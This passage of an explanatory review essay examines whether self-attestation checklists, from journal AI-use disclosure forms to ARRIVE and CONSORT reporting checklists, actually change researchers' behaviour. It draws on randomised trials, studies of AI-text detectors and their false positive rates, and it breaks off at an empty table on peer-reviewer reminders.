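# Do self-attestation checklists change how researchers use AI tools?

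## What a self-attestation is and how to tell whether it works

A self-attestation is a statement by a person or organisation about its own conduct, given to someone who relies on it. Researchers make such statements whenever they submit a paper, by ticking a box to confirm that they followed a reporting guideline (a list of what a given type of paper should include), or that they did or did not use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. AI companies make them when they report that they tested a new model as their own published safety framework requires. Journals, conferences and governments rely on these statements partly because they take little effort to collect, since the person who knows what happened does the reporting.

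Self-attestation checklists do little on their own to change how researchers use AI tools. Most authors fill in the form and carry on as before. In a randomised trial, a required checklist did not bring papers on animal research into full compliance with their guideline. In 2026, however, the machine-learning conference ICML checked whether reviewers had kept a promise not to use LLMs, and rejected papers over broken promises. Attestations begin to matter when someone other than the signer can compare them with evidence and a false one has consequences.

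### What stands behind the signature

Outside academic publishing, "attestation" has a stricter meaning. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes how it works for products. Someone tests, inspects or audits the product, and someone reviews the results and decides whether it meets the requirements, before anyone signs. The signed statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity if it comes from the manufacturer, or a certification if it comes from an independent body. Even a supplier's declaration needs supporting documents, such as test reports, whereas a ticked box in a journal's submission system is often based only on the author's memory.

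According to Carnahan and Phelps, a supplier's own word is generally used where a failure would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can take the faulty product off the market. That test is reasonable for research too. An undeclared grammar correction probably passes because it does little harm. A false statement about how a clinical trial allocated its patients could do much more, so self-attestation there needs to be backed by penalties or a working system of retraction, which a signature alone doesn't provide. A note to Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), an entry in an online vocabulary of technical standards, warns that a statement of conformity does not in itself give a contractual or legal guarantee.

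### From the rule to the work

There are four steps between a rule and a change in behaviour: the journal announces the rule, the author completes the form, the paper contains what the author reported on the form, and the work itself changes. Any of the first three can happen without the next.

In an invented example, a journal has 100 authors, 60 of whom use an LLM to write. The journal starts requiring authors to declare such use and adds a compulsory question to its submission form. All 100 authors answer it, so the completion rate is 100%, which would look like complete success to an editor who measured nothing else. But only 15 authors tick "yes", so 45 of the 85 "no" answers are false. Some of those 45 authors lied, and others took "use" to mean something more than polishing sentences. Of the 15 who ticked "yes", 10 remember to put a statement in the paper. The disclosure rate, the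 share of papers whose authors declare AI use, is therefore 15% on the forms and 10% in print. The same 60 authors still use an LLM, as they did before the rule.

Real journals show a similar pattern. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 journals had AI policies, but only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 disclosed AI use. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. They did not have the policies' adoption dates, so some of the papers may have been published before their journal had a policy.

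Reporting compliance means that the paper contains what the checklist requires, while conduct compliance means that the researchers did the work as the rule requires, regardless of what the paper reports. A checklist that researchers first see at submission can improve reporting, but it comes too late to change a completed experiment.

### What an AI-use form is for

Whether the invented journal's form failed depends on its purpose, which could be to restrict AI use, make it visible, or assign responsibility for the result. Suppose that next year 55 of the 60 users declare their use. The form has then made nearly all of the use visible without reducing it. Now suppose that the journal bans LLMs instead, and all 100 authors sign a promise not to use them, but the same 60 continue. The ban has neither reduced the use nor revealed it. But 60 authors have signed a false statement, and if evidence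 turns up, the editor can act on the broken promise without first arguing about whether LLMs are bad for science.

Most journals have not tried to restrict AI use. Of the policies that He and Bu classified, 3,556 required disclosure and 27 prohibited AI use, so the continued growth of AI writing is weak evidence that the policies failed to achieve their aims. The very small number of disclosures is much stronger evidence.

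Publishers and researchers don't agree on which aim of disclosure matters. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, list three usual reasons for disclosure: it stops researchers from taking credit for a machine's work, helps readers judge the claims, and lets editors check a submission against their policy. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, writing for the publisher JMIR, stresses transparency and the author's continued accountability. When Weaver, Seghers and colleagues (2026), in *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure*, consulted the research community about a common standard, participants debated the purpose of disclosure. The International Science Council (2026) listed how to signal responsibility as a question for the next round.

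Responsibility is the hardest of the three to get from a form. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, points out that a disclosure records where a model was used, but not whether the author understands the resulting claims and could defend them. He suggests that authors instead attest that they followed the practices their field regards as sound. He concedes that an author who would misreport tool use could sign that statement just as easily.

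The aims can also conflict. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) gives the example of journals that forbid peer reviewers to use AI. Disclosing AI use then means admitting a breach, and reviewers who didn't use AI can't prove it. Stricter rules reduce what a reviewer gains by answering honestly.

### Why a signature might change anything

An attestation could work as a reminder, as a moral commitment, through fear of being caught, or through legal liability. How we expect researchers to behave when nobody checks depends on which of these mechanisms is at work.

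A reminder helps people who would comply if they thought of it. It should work equally well with or without checks, and it should not prevent deliberate concealment. A moral commitment also doesn't require checks, but its effect should depend on whether the signer thinks the rule is fair. An author who sees LLM editing as no different from using a spellchecker has little reason to feel bound by the rule.

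Fear of discovery gives an author reason to stop hidden AI use only if the probability of discovery (*p*) times the resulting loss (*L*) is greater than the benefit of hidden use (*g*). If *p* is zero, the size of the penalty is irrelevant, so any effect should fade as people learn that nobody checks. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies. Among submissions with a payment decision, it identified 60 in which a participant had used ChatGPT although the study's instructions prohibited AI, and the researchers running those studies paid for all of them.

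Legal liability works the same way, but more slowly. Someone still has to check the statement eventually, but routine inspection isn't necessary, because a court, a competitor or a whistleblower may expose a false statement years later, and the cost can be very large.

The best figures on the relative strength of these channels come from taxation. In *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, Asatryan and Antinyan (2024) pooled experiments on messages to taxpayers, about a quarter of whom complied without any message. A simple reminder raised compliance by 2.7 percentage points. Moral appeals raised it by 1.4 points more than a reminder did, and deterrence messages by 3.2 points more. Deterrence messages stress the probability of an audit and the penalties, as a companion article explains (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024). All three channels therefore seem to exist, but their effects are modest. Some of the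 reminder's effect may also come from fear, since the sender can audit the taxpayer. The comparison doesn't show the effect of legal liability, because taxpayers are liable with or without a message.

Hosseini and colleagues argue against mandatory disclosure of writing assistance. They say a mandate increases transparency only if it can be enforced, and that it is superfluous because nobody can reliably detect AI text. That follows if mandates work only through fear of being caught. If reminders have any effect, an unenforced mandate should still prompt some honest declarations, though probably from the researchers who least needed monitoring.

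### Measuring use without relying on the declaration

Judging an attestation requires another way to estimate what people did. The three common methods are surveys, statistical estimates for large groups of texts, and classifiers for single texts.

Surveys are the simplest check, and anonymity removes the obvious motive to lie. Sehgal and colleagues asked some of 2,500 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. The rest took part in a list experiment. In its basic form, one group reports how many harmless statements on a list are true of them, and another group does the same with the sensitive statement added to the list. Nobody reveals an individual answer, but the difference between the average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. The estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different from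 the result of asking directly.

Sehgal and colleagues then examined the donated chat histories of 408 other workers and found that 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. All the donors used ChatGPT weekly, compared with 63% of those surveyed, and they had made over 1,700 submissions each on average, which gave them many chances to use it. Still, if the weekly users in the survey behaved like the donors and nobody else ever used AI, the true figure would be about 43%, three times the list estimate. Whether one counts workers or submissions matters even more, since only 1% of the donors' submissions involved AI help.

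Group estimates measure LLM use across many papers without asking anyone about it. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) bases its estimates on words that LLMs favour. Given the trend in 2018–2022, the expected share of biomedical abstracts containing the word "these" in December 2025 (*p*) was 33%, but the observed share (*q*) was 50%. Even if every LLM-edited abstract contained the word, the edited share would have to be at least (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*), here 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. This lower bound comes close to the true value if it is based on a set of words chosen so that nearly every edited text contains at least one of them. With such a set, the bound for December 2025 was 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

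The weak point of the estimate is the trend line, which is used to predict how people would have written three years later without LLMs. People who have picked up an LLM's vocabulary push the estimate up, and people who avoid words LLMs use often push it down. Holzwarth and colleagues do not know which effect is stronger. In the 89%, a paper with one polished paragraph also counts the same as a paper that a model drafted throughout.

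*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) sets out another group method, which treats a collection as a mixture of human and LLM-modified text and estimates the proportion of each. It needs samples of LLM text for comparison, and the choice of samples can greatly affect the estimate. For example, Holzwarth and colleagues cite two such studies that estimated 35% and 18% for the same computer-science abstracts. An editor can't learn anything about a particular author from either method.

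Journals need a classifier to detect AI-generated text. Developers train it on human and AI-generated texts. It then gives each new text a score and flags texts that score above a threshold. The share of texts it flags is the detected rate. The share of human-written texts it flags by mistake is the false positive rate. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also makes the classifier miss more AI-generated text.

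Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how often detectors flag human writing and how often they miss AI writing. They used 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and rewrites of those abstracts by 23 LLM versions, and set their detectors to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on a company's earlier models caught over 99% of rewrites by one version and 3.8% of those by the next. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side solved that problem, but the combination flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 1 human abstract in 5,000 but missed 6.5% to 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on the model.

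Detection results also vary with the writer and with what counts as AI use. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports false positive rates from 0.2% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector, for academic writing by non-native English speakers from before ChatGPT. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false positive rates for Pangram and its competitor GPTZero when only the label "AI" counted. When "mixed" counted too, Pangram's rate was much higher, while GPTZero's rose only a little. GPTZero's rate went up about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that after light AI editing, Pangram flagged 64–80% of human abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Many journals allow such editing, so a detector can correctly flag AI-edited text without showing that the researcher broke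 a rule.

### False positives among thousands of papers

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) works through a case with 10,000 essays, of which 1% are AI-generated. A detector catches 95% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human essays, so only 16% of the essays it flags are AI-generated. The table repeats the calculation for papers with lower false positive rates, including the 0.02% that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, and ends with Schnell's second case, in which half the texts are AI-generated.

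| AI-generated share | False positive rate | AI papers flagged | Human papers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 95 | 2 | 98% |
| 50% | 5% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

A false-positive rate of 1% poses little risk to a single honest author, but across 10,000 submissions, 100 of them AI papers, it would put 99 honest authors under suspicion. They would make up about half of everyone flagged. At a rate of 0.02%, only about two would be wrongly flagged. However, that rate is based on one error in 5,000, so the true rate could be as high as 0.11%, or about 11 wrongly flagged papers. The table also assumes that a very cautious detector still catches 95% of AI papers, which is optimistic. If the papers came from the model that Pangram handled worst, such a detector would catch about 20 of the 100.

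A correct flag does not by itself show that an attestation is false. Schnell distinguishes four claims: that a text resembles AI output, that AI produced it, that this particular person used AI, and that doing so broke the rules. Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it. Some of that evidence can come from a provenance record, which is material kept during the work, such as drafts or a version history, that shows how a text was produced. Authors can manipulate these records too, but an editor who has one does not have to guess a paper's history from its style.

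## Animal research: a randomised trial of a required checklist

Animal research provides an unusually clean test of a required checklist. In 2015 the journal PLOS ONE required one from a randomly chosen half of the authors who submitted animal studies, and researchers later compared the two groups' papers. The authors attested to what their papers contained, not to their use of AI, but many AI-use forms work the same way: the author fills in a form at submission and nobody checks it.

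The checklist came from the ARRIVE guidelines (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments). The NC3Rs, a British centre for replacing, refining and reducing animal experiments, developed them in 2010. They list what a paper about live animals should include, from the animals' housing to the statistics. Four items matter most for judging whether to trust the result: whether chance decided which animals got the treatment (randomisation), whether the people measuring the outcome knew which animals had been treated (blinding), how the researchers chose the number of animals, and whether they left any out of the analysis.

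Leaving these things out can mislead people who later test a treatment on patients. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Checklists and Guidelines* (2020), the neurologist Malcolm Macleod gave the example of NXY-059, a drug that protected the brain in animal studies and then failed in a large clinical trial. Most of the animal studies had not reported randomisation or blinding, and the few that had done both found a significantly smaller benefit.

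More than 1,000 journals have endorsed ARRIVE, usually by recommending it to authors and reviewers. *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) concludes that this has not been enough. In recent samples, 30–40% of papers reported on randomisation, about 20% on blinding and under 10% on the choice of sample size. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, a study of papers on anaesthesia, pain relief and animal welfare, found no significant difference in fully reported items in 2015 between journals that endorsed the guidelines and those that didn't. *Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)* (Fergusson, Avey and colleagues, 2019) found few differences among four anaesthesia journals, two of which had endorsed ARRIVE early. Of the 282 papers in its sample that came out after the guidelines, 27 mentioned using any reporting guideline. The next step was to require authors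 to fill in the checklist.

### The PLOS ONE trial

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested a required checklist at PLOS ONE, which was then publishing about 5,000 animal papers a year. They reported the trial, called IICARus, in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*. Between March and June 2015, a computer program assigned 845 new manuscripts to the checklist group and 844 to normal handling, keeping the mix of countries similar in both.

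Authors in the checklist group received an email saying they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist before their manuscript could advance. For each item, they had to give the manuscript page that dealt with it. Authors who didn't respond got a second request, and if they ignored that, the journal let the manuscript advance anyway. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so a false entry had no consequences, though the authors had no way of knowing that. The authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know that a trial was under way. The journal had prepared an explanation for any author who asked about the unusual procedure, but nobody asked.

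PLOS ONE accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group, and the researchers scored only these. The acceptance rates did not differ significantly, so the checklist probably had little effect on which papers the journal accepted.

To score the papers, Hair and colleagues divided ARRIVE's 20 items into 38 subitems and turned those into 108 narrower questions. Eight of these did not count towards compliance, because they only classified the paper or went beyond what ARRIVE requires. Two trained assessors separately scored a copy of each paper with any checklist removed, without knowing which group the paper was in. A third assessor settled their disagreements.

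No paper in either group complied fully. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant subitems in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group, a difference of about one subitem out of 38. Only one subitem improved significantly: 74.1% of papers in the checklist group gave the required details of animal husbandry, such as food, light and water, compared with 52.1% in the control group. These details are among the easiest to add late because an author can ask the animal house for them, whereas a sample size calculation can't be reported if it was never done.

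Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 (91%) had a completed checklist. Leaving out the other 31 did not change the pattern. This resembles the result of the invented journal's AI-use question, where nearly everyone completed the form and very little else changed. The request also kept manuscripts in the editorial office longer, for a median of nine days in the checklist group compared with six for the others.

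### What the trial could have missed

Full compliance required meeting every subitem, and only one of the 672 papers met the subitem on the animals' characteristics and health. The main result would therefore have been close to zero whatever effect the checklist had on the other subitems. Results for the separate subitems are more informative, but Hair and colleagues chose a sample size to detect large changes in compliance with them, such as a rise from 30% to 50%.

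Smaller gains may well have occurred. Compliance was higher in the checklist group on 29 of the 38 subitems, lower on six and practically the same on three. Apart from husbandry, no gain reached seven percentage points. The 38 results are not independent, since they all come from the same papers, but they look more like a slight general improvement than no effect. Hair and colleagues considered gains of this size too small to justify the extra work for authors.

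Reporting of randomisation may be an exception. In the control group, 29.1% of papers stated whether the researchers had allocated animals at random, compared with 41.5% in the checklist group. This difference does not show in the main analysis because ARRIVE puts randomisation and blinding in the same subitem, and reporting of blinding barely changed (18.8% against 19.2%). A gap of 12 percentage points between groups of about 300 papers would rarely arise by chance. However, Hair and colleagues did not plan this comparison in their protocol or test it statistically, so it is a reason to run another trial rather than a finding of this one.

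The scoring was also imprecise. The two assessors agreed on at least 80% of the questions for 71.6% of the papers, but their agreement varied widely between questions. Hair and colleagues measured it with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.90 on whether the title named the species and −0.03 on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. Scoring errors that affect both groups equally tend to make a real difference look smaller. The disagreement also suggests that a trained assessor would have failed some items that authors ticked in good faith.

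Nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts, so the trial gives no count of false entries. Other studies suggest there would have been many. In *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues (2023) examined 250 papers from 2018 with at least one author at a Danish university. In eighteen, the authors claimed to comply with ARRIVE, but none of these papers came close to full compliance. Three included a checklist, and its entries were inconsistent with what the authors had reported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of thigmotactic behaviour* covers 22 rodent studies whose authors claimed to follow ARRIVE but supplied no checklist. Thirteen reported random allocation, and five described the method.

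Some of these authors may have misunderstood what they were claiming. *Reporting preclinical gene therapy studies in the field of Niemann-Pick type C* mentions two journals that require authors to state or confirm that their experiments comply with ARRIVE. But ARRIVE is mainly a list of what to report. An author who treated the animals well and followed the approved protocol could sign such a statement sincerely and still leave half the items on the list out of the paper.

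The trial also could not measure whether the checklist changed how authors ran their experiments, because they had already finished them. The email might have led some authors to plan their next experiment differently, but nobody followed up with them.

### The Nature journals' checklist

The Nature journals got much better results with their own checklist, which they introduced in May 2013 for papers in the life sciences. It had ten items, including the four on randomisation, blinding, sample size and exclusions. In *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019), Macleod and colleagues compared 219 papers submitted to these journals before the change with 224 submitted after it. To see whether reporting was improving elsewhere too, they added 436 papers from other publishers, matched by topic and approximate date. Trained assessors scored copies without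 names or dates, much as in the PLOS ONE trial.

The table gives the share of papers on live animals that addressed each measure. For the first three, a paper counted if its authors said whether they had taken the measure.

| Measure | Nature journals, before | Nature journals, after | Other journals, before | Other journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 10% | 68% | 6% | 12% |
| Blinding | 6% | 63% | 2% | 5% |
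| Sample-size calculation | 4% | 64% | 1% | 3% |
| Exclusions | 14% | 31% | 10% | 12% |
| All four | 0% | 16% | 1% | 1% |

Most of the improvement in reporting came from authors who admitted that they had not taken a measure. After the change, blinding was relevant to 184 papers. Researchers reported using it in 42 of these, mentioned it but had not used it in 73, and did not mention it in 69. The share in which they reported using it rose from 4% to 23%, though some of that increase may come from researchers who had always blinded their experiments and now mentioned it. Macleod and colleagues describe the improvement in experimental design as much more modest than the improvement in reporting.

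An honest "no" is still useful, because readers can then discount the result. Authors also had little to lose by giving one, since "no" was an acceptable answer on the checklist.

Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017), in *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, made a smaller comparison between *Nature* and *Cell*, a journal of similar standing that recommended the same information but required no checklist. They examined 20 animal papers from each journal in early 2013 and another 20 from each in early 2015. In *Nature*, the share of papers with a statement on randomisation rose from 15% to 85%, on blinding from 35% to 100%, and on sample size from 5% to 75%. In *Cell*, the share fell from 5% to 0% for randomisation, rose from 5% to 30% for blinding, and stayed at 0% for sample size.

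Among the *Nature* papers that met the checklist, 47% reported not randomising, 55% not blinding and 40% not estimating a sample size. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the reporting was truthful. It is good evidence that researchers who answered "no" were truthful, because they had little reason to invent a weakness in their own work, but much weaker evidence about those who answered "yes".

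### What the editors did with the form

According to *Three Approaches to Support Reproducible Research* (Science Editor, 2019), written by three editors from the publisher, peer reviewers could see the completed checklist and journal editors monitored whether authors complied. Macleod and colleagues place the requirement at revision, but Han and colleagues, who confirmed the procedure with the editors, write that *Nature* sent a paper to reviewers only after receiving the checklist. In either case, authors completed the checklist while they still needed approval from an editor who would check it.

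The editors attribute the checklist's success to making it mandatory and to their own commitment to monitoring it, which they call resource-intensive and sometimes frustrating. They were judging their own policy, but Percie du Sert and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from comparing the Nature journals with PLOS ONE. Statements about randomisation rose by 58 points at the Nature journals, while the difference between the groups at PLOS ONE was 12 points.

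That comparison still can't prove that the editors made the difference. At PLOS ONE, authors were randomly chosen to get the request, so the two groups should have been alike in everything else. The Nature journals introduced their checklist for everyone on one date, as part of a wider set of measures, so other changes around that time could also have contributed. Macleod and colleagues think it likely that editors and reviewers also began to pay more attention to reporting in general.

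The comparison papers only partly address this problem. They came from 198 journals, with PLOS ONE the largest source, and Macleod and colleagues warn that few of these journals resembled the Nature titles. *Cell* is a closer match, but each group had only 20 papers, so a single paper changes the result by five percentage points. *Cell* also started well behind *Nature* on blinding.

They do rule out the simplest alternative, that the improvement was just part of a general trend. *Reporting quality in preclinical animal experimental research in 2009 and 2018*, another study of papers from Danish universities, found that the share reporting random allocation rose from 24% to 41% over nine years. A journal that introduced a checklist during that time and looked only at its own papers could easily have mistaken this trend for an effect of the checklist. But reporting in the Nature journals improved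 far more in about two years, while the matched papers hardly changed, so the Nature journals' policy very probably had an effect.

It is harder to tell which part of the Nature policy worked. The Nature checklist was much shorter than ARRIVE, and authors under review at a Nature journal have a strong incentive to do what its editors want. To isolate the effect of checking, a trial would have to give every author the same checklist and have editors check compliance for a random half. IICARus is strong evidence that an unchecked request achieves little, at least with a long list that authors first see at submission. The evidence that checking would have made the difference is weaker, though IICARus and the Nature studies are both consistent with it.

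About five in six of the later Nature papers failed at least one of the four measures, even with editors checking. Macleod and colleagues did not see the completed checklists, so they could not tell whether editors had let gaps through or had judged the papers more leniently than the assessors did.

### The cost of checking

Participants in the National Academies' workshop also heard results from a pilot of MDAR, a general checklist for the life sciences, at 13 journals. Editors took an average of 24 minutes to check a manuscript against its 42 items. At that speed, checking the 5,000 animal papers that PLOS ONE published each year would take 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job. Checking rejected manuscripts and corresponding with authors would add to that, and ARRIVE is more detailed than MDAR. The quick checks were also unreliable on some items, where agreement between two people assessing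 the same manuscript was little better than chance.

Percie du Sert and colleagues think journals lack the resources to enforce all of ARRIVE. Their 2020 revision therefore separates ten essential items, including the four key measures, from eleven recommended ones, so that editors can start with a list short enough to check.

A short checklist still needs precise questions, such as how the researchers randomised the animals. *Preclinical pancreatic cancer mouse models for treatment with small molecule inhibitors* applied the ten essential items to 297 papers and found that 66% mentioned randomisation but only 4% fully described the method. In *Animal models of allergic rhinitis*, a review of 470 studies, every paper reported random allocation, but only 34% gave the method and only two papers reported blinding. An editor who checked only for a statement about randomisation would have passed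 all 470 papers, including the 310 that did not give the method.

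## Clinical trials: journal endorsement, author checklists and reminders to reviewers

Clinical research had a reporting checklist 14 years before animal research did, and researchers have tested several ways of getting authors to follow it. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) lists what a paper on a randomised trial in people should include, such as a diagram of how many participants entered, dropped out and were included in the analysis. An international group of trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors published it in 1996 and has revised it three times, most recently in 2025, when the checklist grew to 30 items.

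Two of the items matter especially, because trials often report them badly and readers need them to judge bias. Sequence generation is how the researchers produced the random order of treatments, for instance with a computer program. Allocation concealment is how they hid the next assignment from whoever was enrolling patients. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the placebo can delay enrolling a very sick patient until the next assignment is the drug, and the two groups will then differ before treatment starts.

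### Journals that endorse CONSORT

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than reports elsewhere on 25 of 27 measures, and the difference was statistically significant at the 1% level on five of these. The largest difference for a single checklist item was in allocation concealment, where the pooled share of adequate descriptions was 81% higher in endorsing journals.

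That gain looks smaller in absolute terms, because more than half of the trials in endorsing journals still did not describe allocation concealment completely. In *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues (2016) report complete descriptions in 45% of the trials in endorsing journals, compared with 22% in other journals.

None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the review can show only an association between endorsement and better reporting. Journals choose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that do may also employ a statistician or attract large trials whose authors have professional help with writing. Some evaluations avoided this problem by comparing the same journal before and after endorsement, but trial reporting may have been improving anyway. Turner and colleagues warn about both problems and rate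 the validity of many of the evaluations as low or unclear. Three of the five researchers disclose that they belonged to the executive of the group behind CONSORT. A later review of nine reporting guidelines reached no firm conclusion about endorsement, according to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research*.

It is also unclear what each of these journals did to endorse CONSORT, because the Cochrane review counted any journal that had published a supportive editorial, recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors, or required a completed checklist. Shamseer and colleagues read the instructions of 168 leading medical journals in 2014 and found that 106 mentioned CONSORT, up from 36 of 166 in 2003. Among the 106 journals, 44 required authors to use it, 56 recommended it, and six had instructions too vague to classify. Only 38 of the 168 required a completed checklist,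 and two still cited the 1996 version of CONSORT.

Neither study could determine how many journals checked the checklist against the paper. The pooled result therefore averages very different policies, from an encouraging sentence on a website to a compulsory form that an editor reads. If only the strictest policies work, the average understates their effect and overstates the effect of the rest.

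### Are the ticked boxes true?

*Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLOS ONE* publish the checklists that authors submit, so readers can compare an author's claims with the paper. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for 12 randomly chosen trials from 2016 and 2017. They checked six items that reviewers of medical evidence need to judge bias: the outcomes, sequence generation, allocation concealment, blinding, the flow of participants, and losses and exclusions.

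Six of the 12 papers needed a special version of the checklist, for example because the trial had randomised whole clinics instead of individual patients. None of the six used it, although all the versions had been available for years. One of the other six papers matched its checklist on every item. In each of the remaining five, the authors had claimed at least one item that the paper did not report properly or did not report in the place given on the checklist.

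Only one paper adequately described how the researchers had generated the random sequence, so minor faults, such as misplaced information or page numbers that shifted between submission and publication, don't explain most of the result. The small sample is a bigger problem. With five failures in six papers, the true share of checklists with at least one inconsistency could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. This is the most direct test of whether authors' checklists are accurate, but it supports little more than the conclusion that false entries are common.

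Many of these authors probably believed what they ticked. In one paper, the authors claimed to have reported allocation concealment, but wrote only that someone had blindly picked a card for each participant. Blanco and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the assignment stayed hidden, or guarantee that the draw came before the treatment. The description may look complete to an author who has never read the guideline's long explanatory document. The item on blinding began with the words "if done", so an author who had blinded nobody could reasonably conclude there was nothing to report. By contrast, "no" was an ordinary answer on the Nature journals' checklist.

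A larger study, *Simple decision-tree tool to facilitate author identification of reporting guidelines during submission* (Shanahan, Lopes de Sousa and Marshall, 2017), tested a simpler claim, that authors had followed the relevant reporting guideline and enclosed its checklist. In 2016 four medical journals asked authors to confirm this at submission or answer "not applicable". The researchers searched the manuscripts for a checklist, a flow diagram or any mention of a guideline. In 91 of the first 300 manuscripts, the authors had given the confirmation, but nothing in the submission showed which guideline they meant. The researchers judged that no guideline applied to 26 of these 91.

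After seven weeks the journals added a link to a tool for finding the right guideline, and a second question for anyone who answered "not applicable". Among manuscripts that had a relevant guideline, wrong "not applicable" answers fell from 37% to 23%, and correct identification of the guideline rose from 31% to 40%. But unsupported confirmations also rose, to 105 of the next 290 manuscripts. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the new wording may have changed the authors' default answer without changing how they reported their studies. Most of these manuscripts were not about clinical trials, but the effect probably doesn't depend on the subject.

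*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) reports on 24 manuscripts submitted to *BMJ Open*, all with a completed CONSORT checklist. Assessors found that, at submission, the manuscripts adequately reported an average of only 4.6 of eight core items. They did not compare the manuscripts with the individual checklist entries, so some authors may have admitted a gap on the form. The journal required a checklist, but four of 28 trial manuscripts that its editors had sent to reviewers did not have one.

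If authors mostly misunderstand the checklist, better explanations should help, but trials that tested this had mostly disappointing results. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* tested a tool for authors at journals that endorsed CONSORT without requiring a checklist. Blanco and colleagues (2020) note that the tool had no positive effect when authors used it at the revision stage, though they also cite a different writing aid that brought a moderate improvement. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) built the guidance into templates for use throughout the writing and found no reliable evidence that these improved reporting.

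### Reminding the reviewers

Peer reviewers already read the whole manuscript, so asking them to look for missing items would take a journal almost no extra effort. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested such a request in two randomised trials. In the first, editorial offices at seven journals, including *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, sent an extra email to each reviewer of a random half of 510 manuscripts on clinical trials. The email listed and briefly explained ten important CONSORT items that authors often report badly, and asked the reviewer to check them and request whatever was missing. The second trial did the same at *BMJ Open* for trial protocols, the plans that researchers publish before they have results, using ten items from SPIRIT, the equivalent guideline. Neither the authors nor the reviewers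 knew about the experiment.

The emails made almost no difference to the published papers. Among the 243 manuscripts published in the first trial, those whose reviewers received the reminder adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items, compared with 66.6% for the others, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). Among the 178 published protocols in the second trial, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%, a difference of 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3). One extra item per paper would be an increase of ten points, which is outside both intervals. The reminder may have had a small effect, but the trials were large enough to rule out the improvement the researchers were looking for.

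This null result could have arisen because the reviewers ignored the email or because the authors ignored the reviewers. To find out, Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, examined the reviewers' reports for 533 manuscripts, all from the BMJ group's journals. They counted an item as queried if at least one reviewer had asked the authors to clarify it. Reviewers queried 21.1% of the ten items with the reminder and 13.1% without it, so the email did change what reviewers wrote.

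This difference of 8.0 points fell to 4.2 points when Ramirez and colleagues counted only queries on manuscripts that the journals went on to publish, and to 2.6 points when they counted only queried items that the published paper then reported adequately. They conclude that rejections and unimplemented requests diluted the effect.

The part about rejections needs care, because these percentages keep the rejected manuscripts in the denominator. A query on a rejected manuscript is lost to the journal, but it can't explain why the published papers were no better, since the original trials scored only published papers. Dividing the same counts by the 302 published manuscripts gives a different picture. (The differences in the table come from unrounded figures.)

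| Share of the ten items | Reminder | No reminder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
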